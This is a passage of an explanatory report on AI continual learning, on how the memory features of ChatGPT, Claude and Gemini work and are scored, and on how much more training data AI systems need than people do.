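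With self-distillation, nobody has to grade the student's answers, and the student gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. Fine-tuning on a transcript of the week would instead train the model to recite what happened, not to do the job better. Self-distillation runs into trouble when the student makes a mistake, because the rest of its answer follows from that mistake and the teacher would never have been in that position. One proposed fix is to have the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onward. A deeper limit is that the student can learn only the teacher's interpretation of the week, so if that interpretation is wrong about what the manager wanted, the student's will be too.

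Patel's more speculative suggestion is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practices there. He compares this to EfficientZero, a system that could probably beat a novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played it for two hours. EfficientZero played dozens of simulated steps for every step in the real game. Patel admits that an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

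Two other techniques change a model less than their names suggest. In-place test-time training adjusts some of the model's weights while it reads an input but resets them before the next one, so the model retains nothing from it. Cartridges leave the weights unchanged. The model writes thousands of questions and answers about a body of material, and a training procedure compresses these into a short block of artificial context that the model loads before each task. This saves memory, but the block is more like a very efficient set of notes than a new skill.

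### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed would start over with a different kind of training. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge must therefore be a rough approximation, which the agent should keep adjusting to suit the part of the world it is in. Training on more data beforehand can't remove the need for this. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake", because a program that generates data is a small world and people have to decide which data is good. He and Javed do want agents to practice in simulations, but only ones that the agents learn from experience and can correct. This is close to Patel's dreaming.

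Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". In the first part of his cure, each weight gets its own step size, which sets how far a new example can move it, and the network learns these step sizes during training. Most would be tiny, so new examples would barely change most old knowledge. The second part is continual backprop, an algorithm that Sutton and his colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Standard training starts with varied random weights and gradually loses that variety. Continual backprop keeps adding a few new units with random weights, and ordinary training then determines which are useful. In the parcel example, the two old weights would stay near 2, and a new unit that happened to respond only to heavy parcels that aren't fragile could add the missing minute to task B without affecting task A.

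The *Nature* paper is mainly about loss of plasticity, a network's tendency to get worse at learning after long training. There is not yet evidence that the two parts together would cure forgetting in a large language model. Sutton hopes to combine them successfully in the next couple of years. Javed said developers could not add the method to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. He expects results to get worse before they get better, and he thinks this is why big labs won't try it. It is also a reason for outsiders to wait for results before accepting the "totally curable" claim.

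### Eight methods, one small model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), a paper by researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, compared several of these approaches on the same tests. It defines continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes, which includes new subjects and changes within a familiar one. The researchers turned existing benchmarks into sequences of stages and scored every method with a table like the one for invoices and emails. All eight methods started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off.

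Of the eight methods, two change only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a playbook of advice. Four others change the model's weights. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning, and SDFT is fine-tuning that also pulls the model towards its own behavior at the previous stage. GRPO is reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question eight times and training makes the better answers more likely. SDPO trains on pairs of the model's own better and worse answers. The remaining two are Cartridges and in-place test-time training.

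The researchers first trained the model on 500 examples from each of three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged, so a system can evidently forget when its instructions are overwritten too. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above where they began. Scores for Cartridges and in-place test-time training mostly stayed flat or declined.

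The next test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The model had to learn the new facts without losing others that had stayed the same. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, at 0.24 out of 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained 6.2 points on changed facts in the second of three stages, but its gain averaged only 1.6 points over the whole sequence.

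However, many of the supposed changes were only reformatting, and the scoring gave no credit for answers that were nearly right. When the researchers removed the reformatting cases and used finer scoring, SDFT's losses disappeared, but it still had not learned the changed facts. SDPO and GRPO did learn a little. Both scored about 0.22 in the final stage, which for SDPO was up from 0.17 before training. The paper's term for the original failure, "catastrophic memorizing", therefore seems too dramatic. The finding that most methods barely learned the new facts is better supported.

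In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO, which had done well on facts, got worse, probably because share prices are a noisy reward. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. But each year had only 50 test reports, and only one future year was left by the end of the sequence. Random guessing would get at least 31 out of 50 (62%) right about 6% of the time.

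The last test was the most like a job. An agent had to complete chains of steps in a copy of an app such as Gmail, for example creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The small model could not complete any chain longer than one step until the researchers fine-tuned it on a stronger agent's successful attempts, which is a useful way to learn but isn't learning from its own experience. It then completed 40% of three-step chains, but only 6.7% of ten-step ones.

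The researchers conclude that continual learning "is not a single capability", because different kinds of change call for different updates. Retaining old knowledge helps when a trend is noisy, but when a fact has changed, the system needs to replace what it knew. This conclusion is more convincing than any ranking of the eight methods, since a ranking would rest on one small model and about 16 weight updates per stage. To interpret an announcement of continual learning, a forecaster therefore needs to know what the system learned and what kind of change it was adapting to.

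### After hundreds of updates

None of those sequences had more than six stages of training. A job lasts longer, and people who train models report that the problem grows with time. In September 2026, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten discussed continual learning in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?") summarizes what they said. O'Neill explained that when developers keep making small updates for one company and one task, both fine-tuning and on-policy distillation lead to catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, so it preserves general abilities better but can't add much new knowledge.

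Hou and colleagues also report that training on a model's own attempts causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. O'Neill's experience is compatible with that, since small losses at each step can still add up. But his experience counts against the hope in Patel's June essay that small, well-aimed updates would let a model learn a job without losing anything else. Barely changing a model would protect it from forgetting, but a model doing a new employee's job would have a lot to learn.

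Millidge added that a model's progress from the same base eventually levels off, and developers have to train a new one. The three expected the time between new versions to shrink from three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved. Speed alone seems too weak a standard. Cursor could already release a new Composer every five hours in March, and a shared model can change hourly without learning anything about a particular customer.

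Patel hopes for a more personal kind of learning by the end of 2027, in which a model works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, its developer would distill what it had learned into the base model that everyone uses. He thinks labs are wasting an opportunity, since 30% to 50% of their computing power goes to serving customers and currently does little to improve the models. Millidge treats success as likely but not certain. Asked why the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036, he gave a scenario in which models generalize poorly and continual learning proves "super hard".

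### A trial alongside human recruits

A fair test of learning on the job would resemble real work. Suppose several import firms each take on an AI system and a human recruit as bookkeepers for 12 weeks. The recruits know bookkeeping but are new to the firm. The system and the recruit get the same introduction, tools and corrections, and an outside accountant grades their work without knowing who did it. The system may keep notes, but the testers also run it without them to see how much it has learned in its weights.

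The most important control is a copy of the system frozen on the first day, which does the same tasks each week without the benefit of experience. If the work gets easier, both versions will score higher, so only the gap between their scores shows learning. The equivalent for people is a second recruit who starts in week 12. The developer must not replace the system with a better model halfway through, because the resulting improvement would come from the developer's work rather than the system's experience.

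| Part of the test | What to measure | Composer's published results, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | The gap between the system and its frozen copy, week by week | Small gains across all customers, with no figures for a single one |
| Retention | Lessons from the first weeks and general skills, tested again at the end | Tests before each release look for serious losses |
| Updating | Work under a rule that changed in week six, and under rules that did not | No figures |
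| Transfer | A new kind of report, compared with the frozen copy | No figures |
| Cost | Computing, plus the time people spend correcting and maintaining the system | Billions of tokens of customer data for each update |
| Human comparison | The same measurements for the recruits | None |

By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need roughly 350 tasks at each point to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one, so several firms would have to take part. The comparison should also include the cost of supervision because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, human recruits take a long time to earn back what they cost.

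To pass in full, a system would have to gain as much over its frozen copy as the typical recruit gains over a newcomer, keep those gains and cost no more. The testers should also publish the final quality of the work, because a system that starts out better than most bookkeepers has less room to improve, and a firm might employ it even if it learned nothing.

Composer would get partial credit for improvement and retention, but it improves for Cursor's customers as a group. A chatbot with fixed weights and no notes would fail on improvement. Systems that keep notes are harder to judge. According to an advertisement accompanying the September discussion, Patel's team uses an assistant called Grok Bot to find passages in rough cuts, suggest edits based on a file of his preferences, and send him its selection of the best clips. This helps with editing, but in November Patel still didn't have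 the AI video editor he wanted.

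## Do AI assistants with a memory feature have long-term memory?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now all have a built-in version of Patel's file of editing preferences, which lets them use something from an old conversation in a new one. Most people would call this long-term memory. But in October 2025, a year and a half after ChatGPT got its memory feature, *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, a score of zero for storing long-term memories. This is partly because "memory" can mean several things.

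### Three months of Spanish lessons

Suppose Leah uses an AI assistant as a Spanish tutor from September through November. In the first week, she asks it to explain her mistakes in English. In October she flies to Seville for a wedding, and when she gets home she asks for the explanations in Spanish. All autumn she keeps writing "soy cansada" for "I'm tired", using the wrong one of Spanish's two verbs for "to be". The correct form is "estoy cansada".

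The simplest kind of memory is storing facts. The assistant has this kind if it keeps a record of the wedding and of Leah's trouble with the two verbs after she closes the chat.

Retrieving facts accurately is harder. By November, Leah's record contains two contradictory requests about language, and the assistant has to follow the later one. It should also treat her flight to Seville as past. If she asks what it knows about her, it shouldn't invent a sister she never mentioned.

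Psychologists use the term "episodic memory" for recalling past events in order. Leah might ask whether she was already mixing up the verbs before the wedding. The assistant can't answer that from a note that reads "confuses ser and estar", because the note has no date.

Experience can also build skill. After three months, a good human tutor would be teaching Leah better than he did in the first week. He might have noticed that she gets verbs right in exercises but wrong when she tells a funny story, so he has her practise by telling him about the wedding. He might not be able to explain everything he does differently. An assistant could have a perfect record of every lesson and still teach no better in the last than in the first.

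### From a chat to a note and back

Since an assistant's memories are mostly text that the harness stores, the first step is choosing what to save. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as a user telling it to remember a trip. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming* compares this to dealing with a person who writes down a few things and forgets the rest.

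Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also had a background process that picks out what might be useful later from a user's old chats. OpenAI calls this dreaming, but it is unrelated to the simulated practice that Patel calls by the same name. The 2026 version revises its notes as time passes. If a note says the user is going to Singapore in July, the process changes it after the trip to say that she went.

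Claude saves notes during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next chat already has the new date, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Until August 2026, Claude instead summarized conversations after they ended, according to Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026). Gemini draws what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalized insights" from stored chats and keeps a separate list of instructions from the user.

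Leah probably never asks the assistant to remember "soy cansada", so the software has to identify the mistake as worth a note. Some gaps in an assistant's memory are deliberate. For example, Claude by default saves nothing about a user's health, religion or politics, and it won't save a government ID number or a criminal record even if the user asks.

The next step is retrieval, since the model can only use a note that reaches its context window. On paid plans, Claude can search old chats by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks for passages related to a request and adds them to the model's input. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the extra context is likely to improve the answer. A saved note can therefore go unused. If Leah asks for "a quick exercise", the software has to work out that her trouble with two verbs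 is relevant.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saves | Details the user asks it to remember, and a summary that it keeps updating | Topics that come up in chats, and anything the user asks it to remember, within limits | The user's instructions, and insights from past chats |
| How it finds them | Looks for relevant context when this is likely to help | Carries topics into new chats, and can search old chats on paid plans | Judges whether instructions, past chats or connected apps would help |
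| How the user corrects it | Edits the summary, or tells ChatGPT what is wrong | Edits a topic, or tells Claude what to change | Edits an instruction, or deletes the chat that the error came from |
| What deleting a chat does | May leave a separate saved memory behind | Leaves the memories that came from it | Stops Gemini using it to personalize answers |

To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it, and any file or connected app that contains it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the original in place. Gemini deletes stored chats after 18 months by default.

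A summary that updates itself works well for removing finished trips, but less well for keeping exact instructions. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user had treated the old list of memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the change to a summary "really disruptive". OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list.

### How often the notes work

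OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory with three kinds of questions. Some depend on facts about the user, such as which underwater camera she owns when she asks what flash will fit it. Others check whether ChatGPT follows a known preference, such as by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The rest have correct answers that change over time. In OpenAI's example, a user who once asked for dinner in Singapore has since flown home. If ChatGPT's notes are out of date when she asks for takeout, it recommends places in Singapore.

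Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's results for the 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT's memory. Scores rose from 67.9% to 82.8% on facts, from 55.3% to 71.3% on preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% on questions where time mattered.

Those are large gains for one year, but an assistant that misses a known preference more than a quarter of the time is too unreliable to trust with a user's nut allergy. If a request depended on three preferences and the failures were independent, ChatGPT would follow all three about 36% of the time.

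A single score also combines different faults. When ChatGPT overlooks a preference, it may have failed to save a note of it, failed to retrieve the note, or ignored the note when it was in context. Testers could tell these faults apart by checking the saved notes and the model's input after each failure. Developers would need to know which fault occurred because each has a different remedy.

OpenAI's three tests do not cover the order of events or the growth of skill. Their questions are also only about things the user mentioned, so they can't show how often an assistant invents a memory. One test in *A Definition of AGI* does measure this. The tester shows the system 10 to 20 words and, after 48 hours' worth of other experience, asks it to list them. To pass, the system needs at least 90% recall (the share of the list that it names) and 90% precision (the share of its answers that were on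 the list). With a list of 20 words, a system that names 18 of them and one wrong word passes with 95% precision. If it names the same 18 and three wrong words, it fails because its precision is 86%.

Mistakes of this kind occur in ordinary use. Popular Science's *How to get Gemini to remember (or forget) everything you’ve said* found that Gemini's memory worked rather well, but sometimes forgot details or, more often, picked the wrong ones and gave answers that made no sense. Users can't always trace these errors. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says that Gemini's label for answers that used saved information is occasionally wrong. The sources ChatGPT lists under a response may not include everything that shaped it.

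### A score of zero

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the classification over more than a century by giving people many kinds of mental tests and using statistics to group abilities whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and his co-authors chose ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and tested two OpenAI models.

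| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
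| Long-term memory storage | Name a person introduced two days earlier | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

"Retrieval" in this table mostly concerns what a model learned in training. The tests closest to Leah's lessons come under storage, which has ten points: four for associations, such as putting a name to a face or applying a user's rules, three for the gist of stories, films and past conversations, and three for exact recall. One task is to keep using the Oxford comma, unprompted, a week after the user asked for it. Another is to say which of two topics the user discussed first, as in Leah's question about the wedding.

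Every storage test must take place in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off. It is unclear from this instruction whether a product's own memory feature counts as an external tool. ChatGPT's saved memories, which were already available in 2025, were meant for things like remembering a rule about commas. The zero therefore makes most sense as a score for the model without its saved memories, rather than for the product.

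In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still presented GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are both old models now. The 57% figure therefore dates from 2025 and is weak evidence of how current systems perform.

The equal weights have also drawn criticism. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asked whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and his co-authors had already noted that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and would suffer from a form of "amnesia".

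*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescored the results with averages that drop sharply when any one score is low. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, so a single zero makes the result zero (or nearly zero, if a tiny number is substituted for it). GPT-5's geometric mean across the ten abilities is zero, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. But the geometric mean is too sensitive to small changes in a score near zero. If GPT-5 had earned one of the ten points for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 58%, and its geometric mean from zero to about 49%. Forecasters would learn more from the ten separate scores, which Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend reporting.

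The essay *Continual Learning* drew a bolder conclusion from the score of zero. It argued that forecasters can extrapolate a rising score but not one that stays at zero, so any confident AGI timeline is an illusion if AGI requires the missing ability. But the score can stay at zero despite real progress, because a system that remembers half of a word list fails the test just like one that remembers none of it. OpenAI's figures also show a trend, at least for product memory. The essay's argument is stronger for learning from experience, which those figures don't measure, but the lack of a trend there undermines confident long timelines as much as short ones.

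### Are notes enough?

People keep notes too, and notes have advantages over a brain for storing facts. Leah can read much of what the assistant has stored about her, and correct or delete it. A text file would also easily pass the word-list test, which most adults would probably fail.

Notes can also hold procedures, not just facts. Hou and colleagues describe systems that write reusable procedures into a "skill library" and revise their own working rules after feedback. They treat this as a form of continual learning because the system as a whole becomes more capable, even if the model inside it never changes. The written playbook that helped a Qwen model finish more three-step tasks is a modest example. A model that already teaches Spanish well may need only a page of notes about Leah to tutor her.

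*A Definition of AGI* takes the opposite view and calls such arrangements "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. For example, developers use huge context windows in place of long-term memory. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They also think retrieval hides two more weaknesses: models can't reliably recall what they learned in training, and they have no lasting memory of their own experience that they can update. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a small add-on to the weights that keeps adjusting as the system works. They worry partly because people who mistake a workaround for the real ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

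*Continual Learning* likewise distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it. Its example, a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week, is a poor one because a written log would fix that. Leah's tutor is a better example. Somebody has to notice that Leah's mistakes come out in funny stories before anyone can write it down, and a tutor may also learn things that nobody ever puts into words. An assistant that depends on notes would miss those things, like the second student in Patel's saxophone analogy.

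A trial could measure how much notes leave out. A language school could randomly divide a few hundred students like Leah into three groups. The first would stay with the tutors who have taught them for three months, the second would get equally good tutors who know nothing about them, and the third would get new tutors who have read the old tutors' notes. A week after one lesson, the school would count each student's usual mistakes in conversations on fresh subjects. If mistakes fell by 30% with the old tutors, 10% with the uninformed ones and 25% with those who read the notes, then the notes provided 15 of the 20 percentage points gained from three months of acquaintance.

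The school could then try the assistant on more such students, with memory on for half of them and off for the rest. If memory adds 20 points or more, notes are enough memory for this job, whether or not the model's weights change. If the gain stays around 15 points however good the notes become, the missing five points are what the skeptics have in mind. The school should repeat the trial after a year, in case a longer record makes the right note harder to find. It should also set a minimum for accuracy, such as following 95% of the preferences that students have stated. ChatGPT, which scored 71.3% on OpenAI's own test, would probably miss that minimum.

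## How much more data do AI systems need than people do?

Memory lets a learner keep its experience, but sample efficiency determines how much experience it needs. A Spanish tutor who never forgot a lesson would still be a poor one if he needed a thousand lessons to notice that Leah makes her mistakes when telling funny stories. People seem to need much less experience than AI systems do. Estimates of the difference range from hardly anything to almost a million times, mostly because the people making them count different things.

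### What to count

A learning curve shows how a learner's skill grows with the amount of data it has seen. Suppose Ana and Ben are learning to grade coffee by taste. Ana grades 80% of cups correctly after tasting 50, while Ben needs 500, so at that level Ana is ten times as sample-efficient. To reach 60%, Ana needs 20 cups and Ben needs 30, so there she is only 1.5 times as sample-efficient. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, compared algorithms in much the same way, by counting the samples they needed on Atari games and control tasks.

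It is harder to compare how much data people and AI systems need when they start with different knowledge, because someone has to decide whether earlier experience counts. People bring a great deal of it to almost everything they learn. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues with a simple platform game. People finished the original game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and monsters. Most such changes in a similar game had little effect on a reinforcement learning program, which had no prior knowledge of what the objects were for.

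### From words to eyesight

The simplest estimate counts only words. Children hear between 250,000 and 1,000,000 words a month, according to *Learning and Long-Term Retention of Large-Scale Artificial Languages*. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* assumes 3,600 words an hour for eight hours a day, or 42 million words over four years, which is within that range. At those rates, a 13-year-old has heard between 39 million and 156 million words. Researchers often round this to 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens.

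Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, an open model, on 40 trillion tokens. That is about 300,000 times as many as the 13-year-old has heard, or between 200,000 and 800,000 times across the range of estimates for the child.

But children also see, hear and touch things. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old's eyes had already sent the brain about 57 times as much data as a large language model's training text contained. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects two of his assumptions. LeCun had each fiber of the optic nerve carrying 10 *bytes* a second, when measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10 *bits*, and he counted both eyes in full although they see much the same scene. The corrected sum for a 12-year-old is:

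1 million fibers × 10 bits × 1.2 for the second eye × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 quadrillion bits

At about four bits per token, 40 trillion tokens contain about 160 trillion bits. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model, so including what the child sees changes the ratio by a factor of more than four million.

| What is counted | Person | Model | Model's data compared with the person's |
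|---|---|---|---|
| Language up to age 13 | 130 million tokens | 40 trillion tokens | 300,000 times as much |
| Language and senses up to adulthood, converted to tokens | Tens to hundreds of billions | 40 trillion tokens | Roughly 100 to 4,000 times as much |
| Signals from the eyes up to age 12 | 2.4 quadrillion bits | 160 trillion bits | One fifteenth as much |

The middle row uses Patel's estimate of how many tokens a person's senses supply. This estimate is much lower than the number of bits would suggest, and there is no agreed way to convert bits into tokens. Much of what the eyes send is also repetitive.

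Patel points out that people who grow up blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, which is a good reason not to rely on the last row. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, made the same argument in the comments on the LessWrong essay. He added that anyone who counts a child's eyesight should also count the images that developers use to train their models. Eyesight matters for learning to drive, but it can't be the main reason that people learn mathematics or law from so few examples.

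### Patel's "black hole" of data

Patel argued that the gap is huge in another June 2026 essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimated that a person is exposed to about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a leading model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions, which he called "close to a million fold difference". A million-fold difference would require 200 trillion tokens, so his figure is based on the high end of his range.

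He mainly argued that models had improved because developers gave them more and better data, and that there was little sign of them becoming better learners. He cited job advertisements from companies that sell training data to AI labs, including one for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. He said each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers and grading guides.

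One common objection is that evolution has already trained people for hundreds of millions of years. Patel replied that the human genome is too small to hold as much information as a trained model's weights. Its about three billion letters would fit in less than one gigabyte, while the weights of leading models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good learning rules and goals, and that people still do the learning within their lifetimes.

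Another objection is that larger models learn more from each token, and the brain, with 100 trillion or more connections, is larger than any current model. Patel answered with a formula from "Chinchilla", a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues. It predicts a model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting the next token, from its number of weights *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

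loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is error that no model could avoid, and the other constants come from experiments. When a developer splits a fixed amount of computing optimally between model size and data, the *N* term is β/α times as large as the *D* term. An infinitely large model would have no *N* term, so its *D* term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss. The model would therefore need (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data. With the study's values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that factor is about 8.5, close to Patel's figure of ten.

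This result applies only to models that start from the best division. Many current models are smaller than that division would make them, because small models are cheaper to run, and their developers compensate with extra data. If a developer used 100 times the best amount of data for a model's size, the same formula gives a possible saving of about 140 times, which is much more than Patel allowed for but still far short of 300,000.

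A reader raised the better objection that people are bad at predicting the next word. Language models had overtaken them by 2022, so a person and a model with the same loss would not have the same skills. A leading model has also learned far more than any one person, including dozens of languages and the contents of medical and legal textbooks. A fair comparison would exclude the extra data that went into learning those.

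Patel's argument is stronger for skills a model learns after pretraining. He wrote that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but a pretrained model still needs an enormous amount of practice. In reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task. A pass-or-fail result supplies at most one bit of information. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, this comes to less than one bit for every 10,000 tokens the model writes when the chains of reasoning are longest.

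Yet the same model can often pick up a new notation from a single example in its context window, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the instructions once. For skills like these, models may need no more examples than people do. The gap after pretraining is therefore largest for skills that nobody can explain in a few pages, such as Patel's taste in video clips.

### Better textbooks or better students?

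Patel then paid for an experiment to test his claim about data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took publicly known recipes for building and training a model, and a public collection of text, from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text. For example, they could train GPT-2's 2019 design on carefully filtered web text from 2025. They scored every model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests of mostly multiple-choice questions.

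Better data cut the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, with data accounting for about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The study is only indirect evidence about sample efficiency, because it measured computing rather than the number of examples.

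The experiment was also small. Patel later said it used between tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps $100,000 of computing. The largest runs took 10¹⁹ operations, about a hundred million times fewer than the 10²⁷ that Greenblatt expected of leading models. Patel and Han warned that filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to store low-quality text as well as good text. They also thought model research was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small runs can't show.

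Some improvements to models yield large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one design saves 10% of the computing in a fairly small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If many real improvements are like this, the study underestimates how much the models themselves have improved.

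The study also stops in 2025. Using figures that OpenAI published, Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More computing power, better data or better learning could each explain this acceleration, so it doesn't show that sample efficiency has improved. But assuming that the pattern of 2019 to 2025 still holds is now risky.

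### Training on a child's share of words

A more direct approach is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and see what it learns. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition with one track for models trained on up to 100 million words and another for models trained on up to 10 million.

Many of the tests present two nearly identical sentences and check whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. On BLiMP, the best-known test of this kind, the top model chose correctly 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*). Individual adults score about 90%. For basic grammar, then, models seem to need a small multiple of the data people need, rather than 300,000 times as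 much.

Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 100 million words did hardly better than chance at forming questions, a harder test of grammar, and that more data did not help. Children reach adult-like grammar by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. The models also had the advantage over children of reading the same text several times, which the first two competitions did not limit. Speech addressed to children did not reliably help the models more than Wikipedia did, which suggests that models learn from language differently than children do.

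Wilcox (2025), written by the challenge's organizers, is more positive, concluding that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in the way a child plausibly would.

The third BabyLM competition capped training text, counting repeats, at 100 million words in the smaller track and a billion in the larger one. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that new model designs and training methods worked best, while the popular idea of ordering text by difficulty was less effective. The models also had too little data to become good at in-context learning. Earlier research had suggested that the circuits for it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Current models may therefore learn quickly from a few examples only because they were first trained on many times more words than a child ever hears.

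In September 2026, the leading model in the smaller track scored 42.25 overall. Yang, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) that this score averages nine very different measures, so it does not mean that the model understands 42% of English. The two models by Yang and colleagues and their eight closest rivals scored from 36% to 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would give 37.5%.

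These results show that nobody has publicly closed the gap, but they don't show that closing it would be hard. Most entrants are small teams training tiny models. Labs with far more computing power can get text cheaply, so they have had little reason to use less of it.

### Learning to drive

Patel's essay also mentions that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. By about mid-2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered roughly 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers had covered 10 billion miles while supervising its driving system. Those distances are about 330,000 times and 17 million times what the teenager drove in practice.

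The gap is much smaller if the teenager's earlier life is counted. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours of seeing, moving and judging distances. Waymo's miles took perhaps 6.7 million hours, or about 70 times as long, and Tesla's took about 3,600 times as long. Patel estimated that the gap is between 1,000 and 10,000 times even with this experience included, which fits Tesla but not Waymo. However, neither company's mileage is an exact measure of its training data, because they don't necessarily train on every mile and Waymo adds billions of simulated ones.

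*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes much of the remaining difference to the car's computer, which can only hold a small model. Smaller models need more data to reach the same skill. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at low precision, while the brain has thousands of times as many connections.

Byrnes proposed a fairer comparison, in which a general learning program spends 18 years' worth of time in games and other virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. He argued that no known program would learn to drive this way, because otherwise a company would have done it already instead of collecting millions of miles. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a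 person from about two years of varied real driving. They seriously disagree about how close the solution is, but both accept that nobody has it yet.

### One training run, many copies

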